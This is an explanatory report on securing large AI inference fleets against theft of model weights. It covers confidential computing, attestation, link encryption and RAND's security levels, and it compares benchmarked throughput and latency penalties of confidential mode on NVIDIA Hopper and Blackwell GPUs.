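# Throughput and latency costs of securing large AI inference fleets

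## What does hardening an inference fleet involve?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a reply to text from a person or program. An inference fleet is the set of servers a developer uses to do this, usually machines built around graphics processors (GPUs). Hardening a fleet means making it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from those servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

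A fleet hardened in this way may answer fewer requests than an unprotected one, or take longer to answer them, and the size of that loss affects whether developers will accept the protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their output. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market.

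### Why the weights are exposed

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, considers a model's weights the asset most worth guarding because they hold the result of everything the developer spent on training. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief who takes the weights avoids that cost but still needs enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is easier to steal and which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

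A developer can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but must decrypt them before running the model, because inference consists largely of matrix multiplications that require the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would in principle remove this problem. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judge it too immature for the scale and speed that inference requires.

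The weights, prompts and answers therefore sit decrypted in the memory of the machines that serve the model. Asad and Grunseid point out that on an ordinary server, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and anyone with sufficient physical access can access this material. A developer can lock one archived copy of the weights in a vault, but a large fleet holds many working copies, and a thief needs only the least protected one.

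### How a server answers a request

A request passes through two phases. In prefill, the whole prompt is already available, so the GPU can process its tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The server stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (for "keys and values") so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. The cache takes up GPU memory and grows with every token of every open request.

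Decoding one request at a time uses the GPU poorly, because the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token and then does little arithmetic with them. Servers therefore decode many requests together in a batch, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each request. The number of requests a server handles at once is its concurrency, and the memory left for the KV cache limits it. For each decoding step, the CPU must also send the GPU a series of commands (181 in a small synthetic model that Asad and Grunseid built), and confidential computing slows each command.

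Large models need several GPUs. NVIDIA's B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, so it needs at least six B200s before the server has stored any KV cache. Developers split models in two main ways:

- Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into slices and gives each GPU one slice. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results in every layer, in an exchange known as an all-reduce.
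- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Different experts sit on different GPUs, and the data for each token travels to the experts it needs.

Asad and Grunseid mainly tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that has 229 billion weights and uses about 6 billion of them per token. They ran it on four or eight B200 GPUs. A fleet has many such groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model.

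### Throughput and waiting time

Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second across all requests. Time to first token is the wait between a request's arrival and the start of the answer, and depends mostly on prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between later tokens, and depends on decode.

These figures can move separately. The table uses invented numbers for a server that is always full and whose answers are 1,000 tokens long.

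| Case | Requests at once | Time to first token | Time per output token | Time per request | Tokens per second | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64 | 0.5 s | 20 ms | 20.5 s | 3,122 | none |
| Slower start | 64 | 1.0 s | 20 ms | 21.0 s | 3,048 | 2.4% |
| Slower tokens | 64 | 0.5 s | 22 ms | 22.5 s | 2,844 | 8.9% |
| Fewer places | 48 | 0.5 s | 20 ms | 20.5 s | 2,341 | 25% |

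With a slower start, the user waits twice as long for the first word, yet the server loses almost no output, because half a second is a small part of a twenty-second answer. With fewer places, a user whose request is already running notices nothing, and the server has lost a quarter of its output. (New users may notice, if they have to queue.)

The throughput penalty is the share of throughput lost when protection is turned on. It is smaller than the percentage increase in running time. For example, a server that takes 25% longer to do the same work loses 20% of its throughput.

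### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing (CC) runs a workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the hardware that hides the workload's data from the machine's own operating system and operators. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the operating system kernel cannot read a TEE's memory, debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside it, and the hardware can issue a signed proof, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded.

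On the CPU side, the usual TEE for serving large models is a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and memory that the host cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide this. A developer can move existing serving software into such a machine without rewriting it. However, the protected area then contains a whole operating system, including any flaws in it.

The protection must also cover the GPU. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode since its Hopper generation (H100 and H200), and Blackwell (B200 and B300) also has it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from the vendor Phala, explains that the GPU protects its memory with access controls rather than encryption, so computation inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed. Data moving between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU does need encryption, and it passes through a shared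 staging area called the bounce buffer, which adds some delay.

Attestation matters for weights because it can decide who receives the decryption key. In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the process runs as follows:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key management service.
2. When a server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads.
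3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a document that contains the hashes and the public half of the pair.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that TEE can open it, and it decrypts the weights inside its own boundary.

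An intruder who copies the stored files cannot use them, and a server with altered software never receives the decryption key. Someone who has taken over the host operating system or the hypervisor, or who works for the cloud provider, still cannot read the weights in memory.

Two gaps remain even if the hardware works as intended. Attestation identifies the approved code but does not show that the code is free of leaks. The second gap is the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it is an ordinary cloud service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy to get the key. A key service that runs inside the TEE prevents this but is harder to build.

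### Link encryption

When a model is split across eight GPUs, they exchange intermediate results throughout the computation over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. If that traffic is unencrypted, someone who taps the connection can read it, even if each GPU protects its own memory well. Link encryption prevents them from reading the traffic they intercept.

Hopper cannot encrypt NVLink traffic, so for multi-GPU work NVIDIA assigned a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treated the links among them as private. Blackwell can encrypt the links. On the B300 systems that Yin and Wang tested, the host can divide a server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The software that controls the NVLink switches still runs on the host, and customers cannot verify it through attestation.

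### Locked-down serving software

An intruder does not need to break into a TEE if their own code, or someone else's careless code, already runs inside it. Locking down the serving software means allowing only a small amount of reviewed and signed code to access the weights, and allowing that code to do very little with them beyond inference.

RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position in the model. It looks harmless and might be useful for debugging, but it fails this test because anyone who calls it often enough can copy the whole model. Ordinary machine learning software also depends on many outside packages, and RAND doubts that the popular platforms would pass a strict security review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to use as few of these packages as possible and to make builds reproducible, so that a second party can compile the same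 source and compare the result. The comparison would expose malicious code that an attacker had inserted through a compromised build machine.

### Restricted operator access

The last measure, restricted operator access, is a set of design rules that stop administrators and engineers, or intruders who have stolen their credentials, from reading or altering a running protected workload. The rules have to remove remote logins and also restrict the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which a cloud service's staff can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a machine. An operator who can change the security policy there may not need a login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System as a working example. Amazon designed it to give its own operators no access, and an outside firm reviewed that claim.

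RAND suggests that a developer let at most 100 of its own staff run arbitrary code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access more than about most things. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number with access falls to the low tens, and others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

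### RAND's five security levels

How much hardening a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks |
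| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks for security teams, not as a formal standard. The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3, based on her personal impression from working with the companies.

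RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, with conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic also report. Its SL4 list includes "Confidential computing (when available)", SL5 includes every SL4 measure, and RAND describes an overwhelming consensus among its experts. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attack and run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and never leave it. RAND added that confidential computing on GPUs was still immature in mid-2024 and lacked the physical protection it asked for, so switching on a GPU's confidential mode is only part of what it recommends.

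Besides weights, a lab's secrets include research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation and which a hardened server does little to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a set of security levels for this know-how, parallel to those for weights.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to turn the top level into requirements. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from AI labs, data centre operators and government specialists. The project aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could reach it within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and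 a state's infrastructure.

Thiergart and colleagues name a lab approaching fully automated AI research and development as a primary use case. They argue on economic and military grounds that, at that stage, a model's value comes more from doing research inside the lab than from serving customers, and rival states have correspondingly strong reasons to steal or sabotage it. The protected network therefore has no connection to the outside world, and the fleet on it serves only the lab. Inference runs inside weight enclaves, the only parts of the network where the weights may exist. These are isolated subnetworks that run only tested and signed code and have a physical cap on outgoing data. The draft also calls for attestation, encrypted links between chips, two-person approval of critical operations, and hardware features that current chips lack. It therefore includes all four kinds of measure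 in some form.

The document is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chip features. It lists open questions that could change the requirements, including whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether the checks on code are workable for inference. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart still considered it unresolved whether inference could continue at all under SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present course, AI research will likely reach the threshold of automation before any lab reaches SL5.

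## Why does confidential computing slow a GPU server down?

Confidential computing barely affects the arithmetic inside a GPU. It slows the traffic between the GPU and the CPU that directs it. Yin and Wang measured both on a B300, with protection off and with protection on:

| Test on a B300 | Protection off | Protection on | On relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two large matrices | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | 0.998 |
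| 96,000 multiplications in a row | 7,029 ms | 7,038 ms | 1.001 (time) |
| Accessing GPU memory | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | 0.912 |
| Copying from CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 0.203 |
| Copying from GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 0.211 |

Matrix multiplication runs at normal speed because access controls, not encryption, protect the GPU's memory. The memory test lost 9%, which Yin and Wang call modest, but their chain of 96,000 multiplications, using 6.4 GB of weights in the same memory, took only 0.1% longer.

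Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing reserves 700 MB of a B200's memory, less than half a percent, and does not raise power consumption.

Confidential computing needs to encrypt the CPU's memory, the connection between CPU and GPU and, on Blackwell, the links between GPUs, according to Verma and Drean (2026) in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Both work for Tinfoil, a company that serves models in confidential hardware. Encrypting the links between GPUs slows things further when a model is split over several of them, but even a server with a single GPU slows down because of the connection to the CPU.

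### How data crosses between CPU and GPU

On an ordinary server the GPU fetches data straight from the CPU's memory. A confidential virtual machine closes its memory to all devices, including the GPU, so the two need a detour. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the manufacturer, describe it. For data on its way to the GPU, it works like this:

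1. The virtual machine marks some of its memory pages as shared. Anyone on the host can read these pages, which form the bounce buffer.
2. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine encrypts the data and places the result in the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory.

Returning data goes through the same steps in reverse. Both ends also keep a counter that increases with each message. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the counters no longer match and decryption fails. Messages therefore have to arrive in a strict order.

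Confidential computing adds an extra copy and some CPU encryption work to transfers between the CPU and GPU. Neither takes long for the few kilobytes transferred while a model generates a token. Serving software still slows down noticeably because it sends the GPU many small commands and relies on copies that run in the background.

### Each command to the GPU takes longer

Most commands that a CPU sends to a GPU submit a kernel, a small program that carries out one piece of the model's calculation on the GPU. Without confidential computing, the CPU writes its commands to a queue in ordinary memory, and the GPU reads them from there. With confidential computing on, the CPU sends every kernel submission through an encrypted channel to a control processor on the GPU.

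Asad and Grunseid timed submissions to the GPU with a test program that contained no serving software. On one B200, a submission took 3.45 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it. Waiting for the GPU to report that it had finished took about 1.6 microseconds in both cases.

Twelve microseconds per submission adds up because each decoding step needs many submissions. In their main example, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on one B200 with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They ran eight requests at once, so each decoding step produced eight tokens.

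- Without protection the server produced 1,772 tokens per second. Eight tokens therefore took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 ms.
- With protection it produced 1,179 tokens per second, so a step took 6.79 ms.
- The difference is 2.28 ms. At a little over 12 microseconds per submission, that corresponds to about 185 submissions per step.

With confidential computing on, each step took 50% longer, which cut throughput by 33%. The added time is the same regardless of batch size, so the percentage increase in step time shrinks as the batch grows. Asad and Grunseid project that the increase would fall from 50% towards 15% at the batch sizes common in production.

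Sending the GPU fewer commands reduces the slowdown. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU commands that the CPU can replay with a single submission. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic decoding step with 181 matrix multiplications, five in each of 36 layers and one at the end. When the CPU submitted these one by one, the step took 2,644 microseconds without confidential computing and 6,358 with it, 2.41 times as long. With the whole step in one graph, the times were 2,500 and 2,589 microseconds, a ratio of 1.04.

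Real serving software does not reach 1.04, which Asad and Grunseid call an unrealistic floor. vLLM already used graphs in the Qwen example, but it splits them at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), so Asad and Grunseid count about 185 submissions per step instead of one. Some work cannot use graphs at all. Verma and Drean mention tools for inspecting a model's internal activity, which forced the server to send every command separately. In their tests, running vLLM without graphs added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the decoding overhead.

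Multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds gives only a rough estimate of the extra time. For the synthetic step without a graph, which makes 185 submissions, the estimate is about 2.2 ms, but the measured figure was 3.7 ms. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum, because they measured about 31 in a confidential partition of eight GPUs. At that rate, 185 submissions would add nearly 6 ms to every step.

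Verma and Drean saw a similar jump. On a B300, a submission went from 7.4 to 26 microseconds when they turned protection on, and the overhead was twice as large in multi-GPU mode as on a single GPU. On Hopper, submissions took only about twice as long, and the number of GPUs made little difference. Most of the extra time went into preparation before the encryption, and little into the encryption itself. Verma and Drean could not explain the jump on Blackwell and think only NVIDIA can, but they expect it can be fixed.

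Confidential mode also disables some of the tools that engineers use to make a server fast. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters, since an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing, and restricts its fine-grained timers for similar reasons. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard timers could return negative durations. Serving software often times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so false timings may lead it to keep a slow one, which slows the server. NVIDIA has changed one of the affected libraries to read a different clock.

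### The scheduler waits for every token

After each decoding step, the GPU copies the new tokens to the CPU, where a part of the serving software called the scheduler records them and prepares the next step. The copy is tiny, about 512 bytes in one of Yin and Wang's tests. On an unprotected server it is also asynchronous, so the scheduler can request the copy, continue with other work immediately, and read the tokens when it needs them. The next step is ready by the time the GPU finishes the current one.

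Verma and Drean explain how confidential computing breaks this arrangement. The GPU has to place the encrypted tokens in the bounce buffer, and the CPU has to bring them into the virtual machine's private memory. The scheduler's request may not return until then, and the scheduler cannot submit the next step while it waits, so the GPU finishes its work and sits idle.

When Yin and Wang requested an asynchronous copy in PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, inside a confidential virtual machine, the CPU thread that made the request was blocked for the whole transfer. PyTorch gave no error or warning, so an engineer who moves existing software into such a machine could easily miss the change.

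Running several copies at once did not help either. GPU programs normally do this with streams, which are separate queues of commands that can run at the same time. With protection on, a 32-byte copy took 40 microseconds with one stream and an average of 39 with sixteen. Without protection, the average fell from 17 to 13 microseconds.

Asad and Grunseid measured idle time on a B200 serving Qwen3-8B to 64 requests at once. With confidential computing on, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms. Power consumption fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU had less to do, not because of greater efficiency or a hardware fault.

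Confidential computing can turn an optimisation into a slowdown. By default, vLLM overlaps the return of one step's tokens with the preparation of the next. Yin and Wang found that this shortened each step by about 3 ms on an unprotected B300 but added about 4 ms on a protected one, because the copies could not overlap and vLLM still spent time coordinating them. On an H200, from the older Hopper generation, the same setting made almost no difference once protection was on. Engineers can recover much of the lost throughput by turning the overlap off, or by moving the blocked copy to a separate thread so that the scheduler stays free.

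### Large copies run at a fifth of normal speed

Yin and Wang measured copies to a B300 GPU at about 11 GB/s with confidential computing on and 55 GB/s with it off. With it on, they measured 10 GB/s on an H200 and 11.5 to 11.7 GB/s on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card. The three GPUs differ greatly in speed, so the limit must lie in the encrypted path rather than the GPU.

Other measurements roughly agree. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s on a B200 in one part of their paper and 3.5 GB/s in another, and don't explain the difference. Verma and Drean measured between 4 and 11 GB/s on a B300 for pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. Programmers normally use pinned memory because it is faster, but with protection on, ordinary memory was faster, at 15 GB/s.

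The CPU has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core's worth of encryption ran at a time for each GPU. The speed fell from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They conclude that the only way to get more encrypted bandwidth is to use more GPUs.

Yin and Wang's results contradict that conclusion. Like Asad and Grunseid, they gained nothing from extra streams within one CUDA context, the separate environment that a program sets up on a GPU. But when they opened 24 contexts on an RTX Pro 6000, the combined speed rose from about 5 to about 35 GB/s. Their test program for multiple contexts started from a lower speed than the one that produced the 11.5 GB/s figure. They quote NVIDIA's operations guide, which mentions a limited number of secure copy channels. Asad and Grunseid tested threads within a single context, so they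 could not have seen this effect.

Faster encryption would not help much. When Yin and Wang turned off the CPU's encryption instructions, the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which shows that the CPU does the encryption. Turning off just the widest and fastest of these instructions lowered the speed by only 3.4%, so the limit seems to come from how the channels handle each transfer.

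Small copies are much less efficient than large ones. The speeds in the table are Asad and Grunseid's, and the times follow from them.

| Size of copy | Speed with protection on | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | about 31 microseconds |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | about 35 microseconds |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | about 145 microseconds |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | about 7 ms |

Copying 64 KB takes hardly longer than copying 4 KB, so nearly all of the time is fixed overhead. A program that sends many small pieces will therefore be far slower than one that combines them into a single large copy. Setting up the encryption accounts for only 3 to 6 microseconds of the overhead.

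Slower large copies have little effect while a model generates text, because the weights and the KV cache stay in GPU memory. They slow the server down when it has to move either one into or out of that memory.

### Loading a model

A server loads a model's weights when it starts a new copy, switches models or recovers from a failure. Yin and Wang measured how long this takes for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI whose roughly 120 billion weights take up 59 GiB.

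| Loading method, protection on | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default loader with 8 threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| A faster open-source loader | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Eight lasting contexts that copy in parallel | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| The same, with the contexts opened in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The last two methods use extra secure contexts to add bandwidth. Opening and closing eight contexts takes about nine seconds, which is longer than the fastest load. Yin and Wang therefore open them before loading begins and close them afterwards in the background. A simpler version that opened a new context for each of the model's 15 files still took 254 seconds.

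Yin and Wang measured all of these loading times with protection on, so the 34-fold slowdown in their abstract, 287 seconds against 8.4, shows how much a better loader can gain rather than the penalty for protection. Measuring that penalty would have required running the same loader on an unprotected machine. At 11 GB/s, the encrypted path could carry 59 GiB in less than six seconds, so it cannot account for most of the 287. Yin and Wang attribute much of the delay to the default loader reading and staging the files one after another.

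As a rough estimate for a larger model, suppose a developer loads 1,000 GB of weights onto eight GPUs, and each GPU receives its 125 GB over its own connection at the speeds measured on the B300. The copying would take about 11 seconds with protection on and a little over two without it. A server that then runs for an hour would lose about a quarter of a percent of its time to the extra delay, but one that switches models every minute would lose much more.

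### Switching between models

Researchers from the University of Murcia and IBM tested such a case in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). They used one H100 to serve three models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The server held only one model at a time, so it had to load another whenever it switched to requests for a different model. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and the team varied the requests' arrival pattern, grouping rules and response deadline.

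The server's throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential computing, so enabling protection reduced it by about 31 to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the protected server answered about 50% of requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%. With an 80-second deadline, both answered more than 90% in time.

Once a model was loaded onto the GPU, it processed requests equally fast with confidential computing on or off. The slowdown came entirely from loading, which took much longer with confidential computing on. Unloading a model took at most a hundredth of a second in either mode.

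These penalties are so high partly because the setup spent most of its time loading models. Even without protection, the GPU was doing inference for less than half of each run. The software also dates from 2024, before the faster loaders that Yin and Wang tried. A lab with enough GPUs to give each model its own would avoid nearly all of this loss.

### Restoring a KV cache

GPU memory may be too small to hold the KV caches of all the conversations a server has begun. The server can move some caches to the CPU's memory and copy them back when their conversations resume. If it discards them instead, the model has to process the earlier text again.

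Yin and Wang tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and caches of 1.1 GiB that the server restored for each request. Turning protection on raised the time to first token by 131% on the B300, from 405 to 935 ms, and by 43% on the slower RTX Pro 6000. The B300 finishes its own work sooner, so the copying delay makes up a larger part of the total.

The lower copying speed explains only a small part of the 530 ms. Moving 1.1 GiB takes about 21 ms at 55 GB/s and about 105 ms at 11 GB/s. According to Yin and Wang, the restored caches competed for the same channel with the small copies that vLLM makes at every step. When they turned off vLLM's overlapping, the time to first token fell to 413 ms, only 2% above the unprotected figure. The slower copying alone should have caused a larger increase. Their B300 figures come from single runs, so the 2% indicates only that the increase was small.

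Moving less data also helps. vLLM's default settings copied far more data to the CPU than the server needed back. Yin and Wang changed the settings so that vLLM saved only the parts of the cache it had already seen at least twice. On the RTX Pro 6000, with protection on in both cases, the amount saved fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 ms.

### Where the studies disagree

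The studies broadly agree on what is slow, but they differ on which part slows a busy server the most. Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss in their vLLM example to submissions. Yin and Wang rule submissions out, based on profiling vLLM on a B300 with a 27-billion-weight model and 128 requests at once. The time per output token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 ms, and they trace nearly all of the increase to one operation, in which vLLM sets aside new memory and copies a small amount of data to the GPU. This happens about six times per step, and each copy took 32 microseconds without protection and 1,389 with it.

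Yin and Wang give two reasons for ruling out submissions as a cause of the slowdown. First, their chain of 96,000 multiplications ran at normal speed. But the CPU had sent that chain as a single graph, so the test reveals very little about the delay caused by many submissions. Second, they found that running without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally. The other two studies found that it slowed the protected server more. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, the protected server took 1.5 times as long as the unprotected one with graphs and 1.94 times as long without them.

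Even so, submissions can hardly explain most of the 8.7 ms increase that Yin and Wang saw. If vLLM made 185 submissions per step at 12 microseconds each, they would add about 2.2 ms, roughly a quarter of the increase.

Yin and Wang's explanation also has a gap. They estimate that each copy has a fixed setup cost of about 330 microseconds, which they inferred from timings inside the virtual machine rather than observed in the driver. That is about a quarter of the 1,389 microseconds in their profile, but about eight times the 40 microseconds they measured for a 32-byte copy in the other direction, and far above the 31 to 35 microseconds implied by Asad and Grunseid's speeds. When Yin and Wang changed vLLM to reuse its memory for these copies, the server got no faster, and combining some copies saved only 1 ms. Only a change in scheduling made a large difference. Perhaps the copies spent most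 of their time waiting for other transfers, in which case the profile shows where the delay appeared but not its cause.

Asad and Grunseid are not fully consistent either. They first attribute the 2.28 ms loss in their vLLM example entirely to submissions, but later cite it as a typical result of the blocked token copy. They calculated their figure of 185 submissions from the loss itself, so its good fit with the first explanation is not independent evidence.

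According to NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the delay in submitting work is "often the larger factor" for inference, compared with reduced copying speed. The post also confirms that many asynchronous copies become effectively synchronous, but it does not break down the loss for any particular server.

The load may explain much of the disagreement. With eight requests, a step takes under 5 ms, so 2 ms of extra submission time is hard to hide. With 128 requests, the GPU has much more work per step, so the CPU can submit some commands while the GPU is busy with earlier ones. A blocked scheduler cannot submit commands early at any load. None of the studies tested both explanations on the same machine, so this remains a guess. The answer matters less to an operator because the remedies do not conflict. Larger graphs reduce the number of submissions,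 and a separate thread or simpler scheduling deals with the blocked copies.

Tinfoil and Confidential.ai also disagree about which bounce buffer the GPU uses. Verma and Drean say the data passes through SWIOTLB, Linux's general buffer for devices that cannot reach a virtual machine's private memory. Asad and Grunseid monitored SWIOTLB and saw only disk and network traffic. They then watched the encryption library while the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the CPU, and counted 17,505 decryptions of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages itself. Their evidence is better, since Verma and Drean report no test of this point. If Asad and Grunseid are right, adjusting SWIOTLB will not speed up the GPU. Either way, the data passes through shared memory encrypted.

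### What TDISP would change

Bounce buffers are needed because the GPU is an untrusted device that cannot access the confidential virtual machine's private memory. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is a standard that allows the virtual machine to check a device, such as a GPU, and then give it direct read and write access to that memory. A companion standard, IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), encrypts the connection in hardware, so the CPU's cores no longer have to. NVIDIA sells the combination as TEE-I/O.

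This would remove the extra copy and the software encryption, which are the main reasons that bulk transfers are slow and token copies are blocked. Asad and Grunseid expect that pinned memory would be fast again and that network cards could exchange data with the GPU directly, which confidential mode currently prevents. The change might not speed up submissions much, because Verma and Drean found that encryption accounts for little of the time confidential mode adds to them. TDISP also wouldn't speed up encrypted links between GPUs, since that traffic takes a different route.

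NVIDIA built support for the standard into Blackwell, but according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the CPU, firmware and driver must also support it, as must any switch between the CPU and the GPU. In August 2025 they still described the method as a future alternative. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed the B200's confidential mode "with a Bounce Buffer" (NVIDIA, 2025).

Linux support was still under development in 2026. In February, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, submitted code for AMD processors as part of the second of four planned phases. Direct access to private memory, which would make the bounce buffer unnecessary, is planned for the third. For Intel processors, developers aimed to get a set of patches, reproduced by the Linux news site LWN, into kernel version 7.1, a goal they called "quite aggressive". In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the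 necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. All the measurements in this section therefore include bounce buffers.

The benchmarks by Phala, Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and NVIDIA cover only Hopper and Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Rubin, Blackwell's successor, as the third generation with confidential computing. It also lists Confidential Bare Metal, an option for developers who run models on other companies' servers. The benchmarks predate this option, which NVIDIA launched on 21 October 2026 according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

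## How much slower is protected serving on Hopper and Blackwell?

Published throughput penalties range from zero to more than 50%, mostly because of differences in serving software and load. All the Blackwell figures come from vendors. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, and Phala, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai sell products or services built on confidential computing. The Hopper studies include one from a university and one from a Mozilla subsidiary.

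The studies also report the loss in different ways. Some give the increase in time per output token, which is always larger than the corresponding percentage drop in throughput. One team divides the loss by the protected throughput instead of the unprotected throughput, which also makes it look larger.

### Hopper

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Phala, published an early benchmark in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. They ran three models on one H100 and one H200 with vLLM 0.5.4, first with one request at a time and then with the batch size that gave the highest throughput.

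| Model | H100, one request | H100, many requests | H200, one request | H200, many requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3-14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit) | none | none | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The time to first token rose by 18 to 26% on the two smaller models, but that was only 5 to 11 ms.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the penalty stays below 7% for most queries and is almost zero for large models. Their evidence on large models rests on a very slow baseline. The 70-billion-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on one H100, produced about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms. The GPU can read the model's 35 GB of weights from its memory in about 9 ms, so software inefficiency accounted for nearly all of the 400 ms, and a few extra milliseconds would hardly show. However, Verma and Drean later saw a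 similar pattern on one H200, where an 8-billion-weight Llama model lost 8% of its throughput and a 70-billion-weight one lost 1%.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich with some support from Intel. They rented an H100 from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with and without confidential computing, and ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on vLLM 0.8.5. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

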